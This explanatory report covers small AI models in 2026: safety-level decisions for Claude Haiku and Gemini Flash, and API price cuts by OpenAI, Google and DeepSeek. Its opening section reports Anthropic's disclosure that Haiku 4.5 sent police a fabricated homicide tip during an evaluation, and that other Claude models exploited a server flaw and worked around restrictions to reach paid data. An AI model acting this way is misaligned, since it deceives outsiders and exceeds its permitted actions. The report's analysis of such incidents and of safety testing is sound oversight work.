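On July 18, 2026, Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a tip form.

The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not banned submitting forms in general.

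Police didn't learn about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny put that delay at two months.

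Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 along with several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic said all these cases had minimal real-world impact. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It also began changing its training to make the behavior rarer, notified each government agency involved, and briefed the White House.

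Anthropic said most of the disclosed cases involved a model that couldn't finish a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip doesn't fit this description very well, since no restriction was blocking the model. The instructions didn't say that nobody should send invented evidence to the police as an exercise, and Haiku 4.5 failed to see this on its own, as most people would have.

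The 2025 audit might easily have missed this. Its tools weren't real, so a false form would have reached nobody. It measured whether models deceived users or took drastic action without being asked. It had no specific measure for deceiving outsiders, though its general score for bad behavior could have covered that. Anthropic's other cases involved Claude models more broadly, so the incident isn't good evidence that small models behave worse than large ones. It matters for the Haiku line because Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* product page now advertises the model for jobs that include filling in forms. The incident also shows a limit of keeping a model on the lab's own systems, because Anthropic could have stopped this model at any time but didn't know about the problem for weeks.

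### Why Haiku 4.5 got ASL-2

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 under ASL-3. For Haiku 4.5, it ran tests meant to rule out the need for ASL-3 and concluded that ASL-2 was enough.

Most of the argument relied on a comparison with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2 in May 2025. If Haiku 4.5 was no more dangerous than Sonnet 4, it wouldn't need stronger protections. Anthropic also tested versions without the usual refusals to measure how dangerous the model could be, and reported the scores of the most capable version.

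| Biology tests, scores from 0 to 1 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Genetic and protein sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Planning cloning experiments | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Reading scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The prompts for the first four tests included ten worked examples, so the ProtocolQA score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss. Anthropic counts those four tests as one of five evaluations, and Haiku 4.5 was clearly below Sonnet 4 in three of the five.

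The other two evaluations were less reassuring. On the first long virology task, Haiku 4.5 was closer to Opus 4.1 (0.85), an ASL-3 model, than to Sonnet 4. Anthropic said that most of the gain came from designing genetic sequences, a skill the model did very badly at in the second task, and concluded that it couldn't do this reliably. The remaining evaluation tested whether a model could help someone get dangerous DNA past the checks that companies run on orders. On the hardest of its five parts, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 and the ASL-3 model Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42, though neither could pass it reliably.

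Anthropic also tested whether Haiku 4.5 could do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It solved 36.6% of them, almost the same as Sonnet 4 and below the 50% threshold. The policy had no threshold for hacking, but Anthropic gave the model 30 attempts at each of 32 professional-level challenges. Haiku 4.5 solved 15 and Sonnet 4 solved 22.

All of these tests were automated. Anthropic didn't run trials to see how much the model helped real people with dangerous tasks, and it didn't ask experts to probe the model by hand for weapons knowledge. It also skipped the pre-release testing that government partners had done on earlier models, because Haiku 4.5 wasn't at the frontier.

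ASL-2 doesn't include ASL-3's weapons classifiers, its search for jailbreaks or its stronger security against theft of the weights. Haiku 4.5 still had trained refusals, Anthropic's usage policy and the classifier against prompt injection during computer use. But if a jailbreak got past the model's refusals on a weapons question, ASL-2 didn't guarantee that another safeguard would block the answer.

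### Proportionate or thinner?

The ASL-2 decision looks proportionate if the tests measured Haiku 4.5's abilities accurately. A classifier that blocks weapons help does little good on a model that can't give serious help, and it adds computing costs to every request. The decision also gave attackers little new, since they could already use Sonnet 4, which was about as capable in biology and had the same level of protection. Attackers could make three times as many attempts with Haiku 4.5 for the same money, but more attempts wouldn't supply knowledge that the model lacked.

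On a less favorable reading, the smaller model got weaker protections and weaker testing, so Anthropic had less chance of finding out if the protections were too weak. Human testers could have helped explain the mixed virology results. Anthropic also couldn't easily argue that ASL-3 safeguards would annoy ordinary users, because it had said those safeguards should cause refusals only on a very narrow set of topics.

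When Anthropic first used ASL-3, for Opus 4, it described this as a precaution and hadn't decided whether the model needed it. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude 4 You* that if a model might need the protections soon, it needs them now. That argument applies less strongly to Haiku 4.5, which is less capable than Opus 4, but it still counts against relying on a close comparison and automated tests alone.

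The decision was probably reasonable, although Anthropic had less evidence for it than for its decisions about larger models. A year later, Anthropic judged Haiku 5.5 capable enough to need Opus 5's chemical and biological protections, even though it costs a tenth as much for most requests. This makes it more plausible that Haiku 4.5's lower safeguard level reflected its capabilities rather than its price. On four automated tests related to making known weapons, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, but below Opus 5.

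Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, fits the same pattern. At $2/$10, it costs half as much as Opus 5.5 and has Opus 5's chemical and biological protections, including the automated filters. It scored close to Opus 5.5 on three tests of its ability to help with known weapons.

Anthropic still gives its cheapest model lighter safeguards against hacking. Haiku 5.5's safeguards are stricter than Haiku 4.5's but allow more defensive security work than Sonnet 5.5's (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*). They still block penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Haiku 5.5 is enough worse at hacking to justify the lighter safeguards. When Anthropic ran a set of multi-stage hacking challenges with safeguards off, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of them and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, while a pre-release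 version of Haiku 5.5 managed only 3.3%.

Anthropic's newer models again differ in their biological safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes expanded safeguards, which also restrict some research abilities useful for both medicine and weapons. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 don't have them because, Anthropic says, both are well below Opus 5.5 at the kind of work needed to develop new weapons.

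## Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite: when a small model relies on a larger model's tests

Anthropic compared Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, but it ran dangerous-capability tests on both. In December 2025, Google instead relied on tests it had already run on the larger Gemini 3 Pro to assess Gemini 3 Flash, one of its fast, cheap models. By August 2026, the Flash models had improved so much that relying on a larger model's tests was harder to justify, and Google ran the tests directly on a Flash model.

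### Prices since Gemini 1.5 Flash

Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024 and cut its price steeply that August. Since then, the Flash line has moved from the bottom of the market toward the middle. Google sells a cheaper series, Flash-Lite, for simple, high-volume jobs such as translation and classification.

| Model | Date | List price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, after the cut | August 2024 | $0.075/$0.30 |
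| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.10/$0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | $0.30/$2.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | $0.50/$3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | $0.25/$1.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | $1.50/$9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | $1.50/$7.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | August and September 2026 | $0.75/$3.75 until December 31, then $1.50/$7.50 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash cost 20 times as much as 1.5 Flash for input and 30 times as much for output. It also used a lot of output tokens. When Willison, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it used 14,403 output tokens to answer an 11-token prompt, which cost just under 13 cents. Customers could avoid the increase by using Gemini 3 Flash, which ChangeRadar's price-tracking page, *Google Gemini*, still listed at its old price in August 2026.

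Google partly reversed course on July 21, 2026, when it launched 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. 9to5Google's *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, teases Gemini 4* reports that 3.6 Flash used 17% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash. Together with the lower price, that cut the output cost of the same work by about 31%. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) linked the launch to a surge in the use of open models, which can be cheaper.

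### A price with an end date

The half-price offer began with 3.7 Flash, which Google released three weeks after 3.6 Flash. Google called the price "introductory" but also applied it to 3.6 Flash, which had launched at twice that price.

The temporary price suggests that Google wanted developers to build on Flash quickly and would accept less revenue for a few months to get them. The end date also fits Google's plans for its newer models. On November 12 Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents as a "daily driver for agentic workflows". Hydrogen costs $1.50/$7.50, the same as 3.8 Flash will cost from January 1. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (Digital Matters, 2026) points out that Flash is cheaper only until then. Google reports that Hydrogen scores 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of command-line work, and that 3.8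 Flash scores 18.2%. So when the price of Flash doubles, customers can switch to a much better model for the same money without leaving Google.

The offer doesn't show whether Google loses money or makes a profit at $0.75/$3.75. It's also unclear which rivals Google had in mind. In the model card for 3.7 Flash, Google compared its price with those of three American models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Flash is cheaper than all three at the introductory price, but at the standard price it will cost more than Muse Spark ($1.25/$4.25). Even at half price, 3.8 Flash costs 7.5 times as much as Haiku 5.5 does for short prompts.

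Google also discounted its more expensive models, which are built for harder work. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* shows the same 50% reduction, until November 30, for Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. The discount therefore looks more like Google's usual way of launching a model in 2026 than a defense against low-cost competitors. It won't be clear whether it keeps customers until January, when the price doubles.

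### Which Flash models did Google test?

Google calls the thresholds in its safety framework critical capability levels. It also sets alert thresholds below them to warn that a model may be getting close. Its model cards show that it has used two kinds of evidence for Flash.

| Model | Date | Evidence on severe risks | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (larger model) | November 2025 | Tests of the model itself | No critical level reached |
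| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Inferred from Gemini 3 Pro | Unlikely to reach any critical level |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Tests of the model itself | No critical level reached, but two alert thresholds reached |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Inferred from Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unlikely to reach any critical level |

Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* argues in a few lines that Google could rely on Gemini 3 Pro's test results, because Pro hadn't reached any critical level and 3 Flash was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro". The two models came out about a month apart, which makes the comparison fairly convincing.

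By the summer of 2026, Google had no obvious larger model whose tests it could rely on for a new Flash model. *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the flagship 3.5 Pro was still delayed when 3.6 Flash came out. The small models were ahead of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in some respects. This may be why 3.7 Flash got a full assessment, although Google doesn't explain the decision in the card.

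Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that experts tried to get help from the model with two weapons scenarios. Some of them obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios, so the model reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google placed it below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. This is more reassuring about novices than about people who already have some training. The model also reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity.

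Gemini 3.7 Flash was better than 3.1 Pro at working out its own situation, including whether someone was testing it, but it couldn't get around the restrictions in the tests. It did only about as well as 3.1 Pro on stealth tests. It could somewhat influence people's beliefs in conversation, but not enough to reach the alert threshold for manipulation.

Google released 3.7 Flash with updated safeguards against misuse for weapons and hacking. The model card doesn't describe these safeguards, so readers can't tell whether they match those for Google's larger models.

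A few weeks later, Google went back to inference for 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) says the company's assessments found no meaningful new capabilities or "material increases in performance" in the framework's risk areas compared with 3.7 Flash. Unlike with 3 Flash, Google was comparing a new model with its predecessor and claiming that it was about as capable, rather than weaker. There was less room for error because 3.7 Flash had already reached two alert thresholds.

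The card gives no scores from those assessments. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* advertises "substantial gains" over 3.7 Flash, including in software engineering, and performance that often approaches that of more expensive frontier models. The card and the advertisement may both be accurate, because a model can get better at building software without getting better at attacking it. But the two skills overlap enough that a reader might reasonably want to see the hacking results.

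A comparison with a larger model should be safer for Flash-Lite, because the gap in ability is wider. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* refers readers to Gemini 3 Pro's model card for Flash-Lite's known limitations and Google's approach to evaluating content safety. 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 60.1% on a test of finding details in long texts, while 3.7 Flash scored 97.0% on a version of the same test.

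### Does "smaller" mean "safer"?

For any one risk, let *T* be the critical level, *L* the larger model's ability and *S* the smaller model's ability. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The larger model is below the critical level, so *L* < *T*.
2. The smaller model is no better than the larger one at the dangerous task, so *S* ≤ *L*.
3. Therefore the smaller model is also below the critical level, so *S* < *T*.

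The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but any mistake about the larger model carries over to the smaller one, as in OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3. The margin for error was smallest in cybersecurity, because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold there, according to a passage from Google's documentation in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

Once the larger model crosses the critical level, the argument no longer works, because the smaller model could be above or below that level. The lab has to test the smaller model or give it the larger model's safeguards, as Anthropic did for Haiku 5.5 in biology and chemistry. OpenAI can't use the argument for Luna either, because Sol and Terra are already High.

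The second premise is about one dangerous skill, but people usually call a model "less capable" because of its overall performance. Suppose a larger model scores 80 in biology and 40 in hacking, while a smaller one scores 50 in biology and 60 in hacking. The smaller model has the lower average, 55 against 60, but if the critical level for hacking is 50, only the smaller model has crossed it.

Real models have uneven abilities too. In May 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* compared 3.5 Flash with the larger, older 3.1 Pro.

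| Test | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic work tasks (GDPval-AA, Elo rating) | 1,656 | 1,314 |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 72.1% | 77.1% |
| Factual knowledge, with a penalty for wrong guesses (AA-Omniscience) | 23 | 33 |

Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of 342 points means that 3.5 Flash would win about 88% of direct comparisons with 3.1 Pro on work tasks. Some of that gap may come from different reasoning settings, since the source doesn't specify 3.1 Pro's. The pattern still matters for safety, because less factual knowledge might make a model less useful for biological weapons, while more skill at long tasks could make it more useful for hacking. Knowing only that Flash is smaller than Pro isn't enough to predict both effects.

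Gemini 4 Hydrogen makes the second premise even harder to defend. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that Google adapted the model from Gemini 4 Carbon, and *Two Hours of Carbon* (paddo, 2026) notes that Carbon's model card describes Carbon as "based on Gemini 4 Argon". By Google's account, Hydrogen scored 51 on a broad index of AI ability at its default setting, and Argon scored 50. At its highest setting, Hydrogen scored 54. Google therefore couldn't use Argon's tests to argue that Hydrogen is safe because it is weaker, even though Hydrogen costs less than half as much as Argon now does.

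A lab can check the second premise by giving both models the same tests in each risk area. Automated tests would cost much less than another round of work with experts. Google's assessments of 3.8 Flash seem to have been similar, and they make its inference stronger than one based on size alone. Google also compared 3.8 Flash with a model it had fully tested. If a lab compared each new version only with the last untested one, it would allow the same gradual build-up that Wallace and colleagues warned about for open models.

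### Content safety and tone

As GPT-4.1's jailbreak score showed, even a sound argument about ability says little about behavior, which depends on how the lab trained the model. Google tests content safety separately for each new Flash model. It publishes the changes from the previous version in percentage points:

| Automated test | 3.7 Flash compared with 3.6 | 3.8 Flash compared with 3.7 | Better if |
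|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +1.17 | −0.4 | Lower |
| Safety across languages | −0.48 | +5.4 | Lower |
| Safety with images | No change | 0.0 | Lower |
| Tone | −0.47 | +0.2 | Higher |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.84 | +1.1 | Lower |

Most of these changes are small. The exception is a 5.4-point drop in 3.8 Flash's safety across languages, which Google described as a slight regression. A reader who looked only at the severe-risk assessment would have missed this drop, because Google found no material increase in dangerous abilities between the same two versions. Unjustified refusals also went up, so the drop wasn't a trade-off for a more helpful model.

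It's hard to judge how serious the regression is, because Google doesn't publish the starting rate. A rise from 2% to 7.4% would nearly quadruple failures, while a rise from 40% to 45.4% would add about a seventh. Google says people reviewed the losses and found they were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". It used the same sentence in the 3.7 Flash card, where the losses were much smaller, so it's unclear how closely anyone looked at these losses.

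By contrast, i-SCOOP, a business technology site, reports that resistance to prompt injection improved significantly in the 3.8 generation, as measured by Gray Swan.

### Late and thin model cards

Google's documentation was worse in early 2025. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke commitments Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google replied that its report on the model was "forthcoming".

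Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, about three weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert criticized the card as meager and worrisome. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, with one "coming soon". By May 9, Google had removed the promise of regular reports from the card's introduction but kept the promise of a technical report.

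Google's later reports on its large models were more substantial. Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in the same month as the model. Zvi Mowshowitz was still disappointed that Google didn't name the outside organizations that had tested Gemini 3, since they could have confirmed the basic facts. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers outside testing, resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring after launch and the model's alignment.

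Small models benefited less evenly. Gemini 3.7 Flash got a separate framework report, but much of the 3.8 Flash card just refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card. To find the model's known limitations, they have to go from there to the cards for 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash. Google also states in all three cards from July to September 2026 that it has "recently strengthened" its severe-risk safeguards, so readers can't tell from that statement what changed in any one of them.

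One of the 2025 complaints, which a critic made to Fortune, was that versions of a model fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original. A lab that tests only the original could miss these differences. The following year, Google began offering specialized Flash models of this kind.

### The Flash models that Google restricts

Alongside 3.6 Flash in July 2026, Google announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model built to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Google intended it to compete with Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities, and offered it only to governments and selected partners through its code-repair platform, CodeMender. In September it followed with 3.8 Flash Cyber, available only through a vetting scheme called the Fairwind Program. Government authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and software maintainers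 can apply for priority access.

The restriction follows from the model's purpose. The early steps of patching a flaw and exploiting it are much the same. Safeguards strict enough to stop attackers would also hinder defenders, so Google gave 3.8 Flash Cyber more permissive ones, according to i-SCOOP. Google therefore has to rely more on knowing who its users are, though it can still cut off a customer who abuses the model.

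A low price makes this more important. Google's introductory rate also applies to CodeMender when it uses 3.7 or 3.8 Flash. At $0.75 per million input tokens, reading a 10-million-token program once costs $7.50, excluding output. That makes it practical for defenders to check a lot of code often, as it would for attackers. Google doesn't use price to keep attackers out. Among its newer models, Gemini 4 Neon Cyber costs $3/$15, the same as ordinary Gemini 4 Neon.

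In its model card for 3.8 Flash, Google concludes that the model is not materially more dangerous than 3.7 Flash. The card doesn't mention Flash Cyber, a version specialized in security and given looser safeguards, so the conclusion doesn't automatically apply to it. Flash Cyber needs its own hacking tests, even though it belongs to a line of low-priced models.

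## The 2026 price cuts and whether they kept customers

Google's half-price offer on Flash was part of a wider round of price cuts in 2026, and OpenAI made some of the steepest. Between July 9 and September 22, it cut the price of its cheapest model, Luna, by 90% for input and 92% for output. Use of Luna rose sharply within days of the first cut. The evidence that the cuts kept customers is much weaker. After the second cut, Chinese models overtook Luna on OpenRouter, a marketplace that publishes its usage figures.

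### Two cuts in eleven weeks

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna at $1/$6. Three weeks later, on July 30, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for the mid-priced Terra. OpenAI did not change the price of its flagship, Sol. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that such cuts often come months after a launch. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) reported the same reductions for customers who buy the models through Amazon's cloud.

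OpenAI cut Sol's price on August 21 and promised to keep the promotional price until at least November 21, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on its developer forum. On September 22, OpenAI launched GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna at half the existing prices or less.

| List price | July 9 | July 30 | August 21 | GPT-6 version, September 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1/$6 | $0.20/$1.20 | No change | $0.10/$0.50 |
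| Terra | $2.50/$15 | $2/$12 | No change | None that day |
| Sol | $5/$30 | No change | $4/$20 | $2/$10 |

An OpenAI spokesperson said the September prices for GPT-6 Sol and Luna were permanent (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). That promise covers only those two models, so OpenAI can still charge more for their successors, as Anthropic did with several generations of Haiku.

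Anthropic made its introductory price of $2/$10 for Claude Sonnet 5 permanent in August, and OpenAI then matched it with GPT-6 Sol. In October, Anthropic matched Luna's price with Haiku 5.5, at least for shorter prompts.

DeepSeek, however, raised its list prices. Its V4 Flash cost $0.14/$0.28 in August, according to ChangeRadar's *DeepSeek* (2026). V4.1 Flash, released in September, costs $0.15/$0.60 off-peak and twice that at peak hours, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026). Moonshot wasn't trying to be the cheapest either. Its Kimi K3 cost $3/$15 in August, more than Terra, according to ITHome's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026).

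DeepSeek publishes its weights, so other companies can host its models for less than DeepSeek charges. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked 421 paid models on OpenRouter for 90 days up to November 19 and counted 732 price changes, 97% of them on open-weight models. In mid-November, the site listed DeepSeek's October version of V4.1 Flash at $0.02/$0.108. By November 26 the price was $0.15/$0.60, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). OpenAI therefore has to compete with the cheapest host of a DeepSeek model on a given day, as well as with DeepSeek.

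### One company's bill

Suppose a business sends a model one billion input tokens a month and gets back 200 million output tokens. At Luna's launch price of $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, it would pay $1,000 for input and $1,200 for output, or $2,200 a month.

| Model | List price | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $1/$6 | $2,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after July 30 | $0.20/$1.20 | $440 |
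| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10/$0.50 | $200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in August | $0.14/$0.28 | $196 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15/$0.60 | $270 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30/$1.20 | $540 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | $4,000 |

In August, the business would have paid DeepSeek less than half as much as OpenAI. By late September, OpenAI was cheaper, but only because both companies had changed their prices. If DeepSeek had kept its August price, it would still have been $4 cheaper than GPT-6 Luna.

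Luna also wasn't the cheapest model on the market. Franzen's September price comparison includes a small model from the Chinese company Xiaomi at $0.14/$0.28, which would also have cost this business $196. V4.1 Flash would have cost it about $42 on OpenRouter at the mid-November price. DeepSeek's July version of V4 Flash would have cost it $99 at the December 4 price given in overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026).

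### Why the lowest list price may not give the lowest bill

An AI agent working on a program sends the same instructions and much of the same code with every request. The provider can cache that text, meaning it stores the results of processing it, and charge less when the text is sent again. OpenAI discounts cached input by 90%, so cached input for GPT-6 Luna costs $0.01 per million tokens, compared with $0.003 for DeepSeek off-peak. OpenAI also charges 25% extra when it first stores the text, according to an announcement that Willison quoted.

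If 90% of the business's input came from the cache, its monthly bill would fall to about $120 with Luna and $138 with DeepSeek off-peak. Luna would still be cheaper because output would then make up most of either bill. But for a coding agent that reads a billion tokens, 98% of them cached, and writes only 10 million, the cheaper choice would depend on the time of day. The agent would cost about $17 with Luna, compared with $12 with DeepSeek off-peak and $24 with DeepSeek at peak hours.

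Heavy caching is common. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that cached text made up about 90% of V4.1 Flash's volume on OpenRouter in September. Terra's list price is $2 per million input tokens, but OpenRouter's figures show customers paying an average of $0.54 with one provider and $0.78 with another.

Models also differ in how many output tokens they use per task. Huxiu's *GPT-6新模型掀桌，“白菜价”杀进DeepSeek腹地* (2026) cites figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis showing that GPT-6 Luna used about 51,000 per task at its highest setting, up from 41,000 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The cost of a task still fell from about 18 cents to 7 cents. At Luna's price, 51,000 output tokens cost about 2.6 cents. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, V4.1 Flash's output would cost less than that if it needed fewer than 42,500 tokens for the same task.

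The price per attempt also leaves out the cost of wrong answers. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, V4.1 Flash scored 74.2% and GPT-6 Luna 66.6%. If a customer could simply retry every failed task, V4.1 Flash could cost 11% more per attempt and still match GPT-6 Luna's cost per success. In practice, someone has to notice the failure first, and their time may cost far more than the tokens.

The day after the July cuts, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, similarly argued in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that customers should compare the cost of a successful outcome, including retries and human oversight. The advice is sensible, but it's also convenient for OpenAI, whose cheapest model still cost more per token than DeepSeek's.

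### Why OpenAI cut its prices

OpenAI said it was passing on savings from greater efficiency. According to an OpenAI engineering post that Willison (2026) quoted, chips often sit idle while data moves through memory, and GPT-5.6 Sol had found calculations that the software could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. OpenAI said this kind of work helped cut serving costs by 20%, and that other experiments by Sol made token generation over 15% more efficient.

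Those savings are enough to explain Terra's 20% cut but not Luna's 80%. Even if the two gains compound, the cost per token would fall by only about 30%. OpenAI also mentioned better routing and context management, without saying how much they saved on Luna. It probably had a large profit margin on Luna at launch, or decided to accept a much smaller one. ITHome doubted that OpenAI could make money at the new prices, but outsiders don't know what Luna costs to run.

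Competition helps explain why OpenAI didn't keep the savings as profit. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) pointed to Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which nearly matched the American ones at a lower price. This is Reuters' interpretation, since OpenAI didn't mention Chinese rivals in its July announcement, but the cuts support it. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by far the most, where buyers care most about price, and left Sol's price unchanged.

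OpenAI probably can't just wait for Chinese prices to rise. A UBS survey cited by Yicai Global found that Chinese developers' gross margins were mostly between 20% and 40%. If that's right, they aren't selling at a loss to win customers.

Competition with Anthropic seems to explain the later cuts to Sol better. In mid-July, Sam Altman wrote that Sol was already half the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and that OpenAI would be "happy to deliver at one-quarter of the price" (Chang, 2026, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*). Ten weeks later, GPT-6 Sol cost one-fifth of Fable 5's July price. At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Sol mostly with Claude models and said that it did better than Claude Opus 5 on a test of business workflows at 9% of the cost per task (*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*, 2026).

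### What the August discount showed

OpenRouter lets developers use models from many companies through one account, so switching can be as simple as changing a model's name in their code. YipitData, a market research company, describes OpenRouter's users as likely to be price-sensitive and found that they moved quickly to cheaper models. These users are probably easier to win and to lose than large companies with a contract and a completed security review.

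From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter's customers got an extra 50% off Terra and Luna. Together with OpenAI's own cuts from July 30, the discount made Luna 90% cheaper than at launch and Terra 60% cheaper. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compared use before, during and after the discount. OpenRouter has an interest in showing that discounts work, because it earns roughly 5% of what customers spend, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*.

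Daily use rose to 13.8 times its earlier level for Luna and 5.6 times for Terra. Use of Sol, which had no discount yet, rose by only 11%. At 90% off, a tenfold increase in use would have kept spending on Luna the same, so spending probably rose too. Some of the growth may have come from developers still trying out the three models, which had all launched on July 9, but Sol's small increase suggests that price caused most of it.

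Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About a quarter of that gain came from OpenAI's other models and the rest from competitors. So the cheap models mostly didn't replace OpenAI's more expensive ones, at least on this platform during these few weeks.

OpenRouter grouped competitors together in this comparison, so it's less clear which ones lost users. It reported separately that use rose for most major developers and fell for Anthropic, so some of Luna's new users may have come from Claude rather than from Chinese models. In that case, the switch added little protection.

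### Did the new users stay?

More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the discount. In the six days after it ended, about 32% used one of them again, and 18% used them at least as much as before.

Over six days, a customer who runs a job once a month would look as if they had left. The customers who stayed also weren't paying launch prices again. Luna's price doubled when OpenRouter's discount ended, but it was still 80% lower than in early July.

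Total use of the two models was 38% higher after the discount than during it, even though most customers had stopped using them. In a later thread, OpenRouter explained that this was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. A lab might be happy with that result, but it depends on a few customers who can leave quickly.

The 32% looks ordinary compared with earlier data. Tunguz (2025), an investor, used OpenRouter's figures to show that most models kept 30% to 40% of their users after a month, and that GPT-4o mini kept 25% to 35%. The time periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that people who came for a discount were unusually loyal.

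The study also doesn't show how many existing customers would have left OpenAI without the price cuts. It follows customers who tried a discounted model, many of whom may have been new to OpenAI.

### Luna loses first place

In the second week of September, GPT-5.6 Luna was the most-used model on OpenRouter. OpenAI then launched GPT-6 Luna at half the price, but by mid-October Chinese models held the top five places.

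| Week in 2026 | All models (trillion tokens) | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models | Most-used model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 7–13 | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | GPT-5.6 Luna (18.2) |
| October 5–11 | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (41) |
| November 16–22 | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version (65) |

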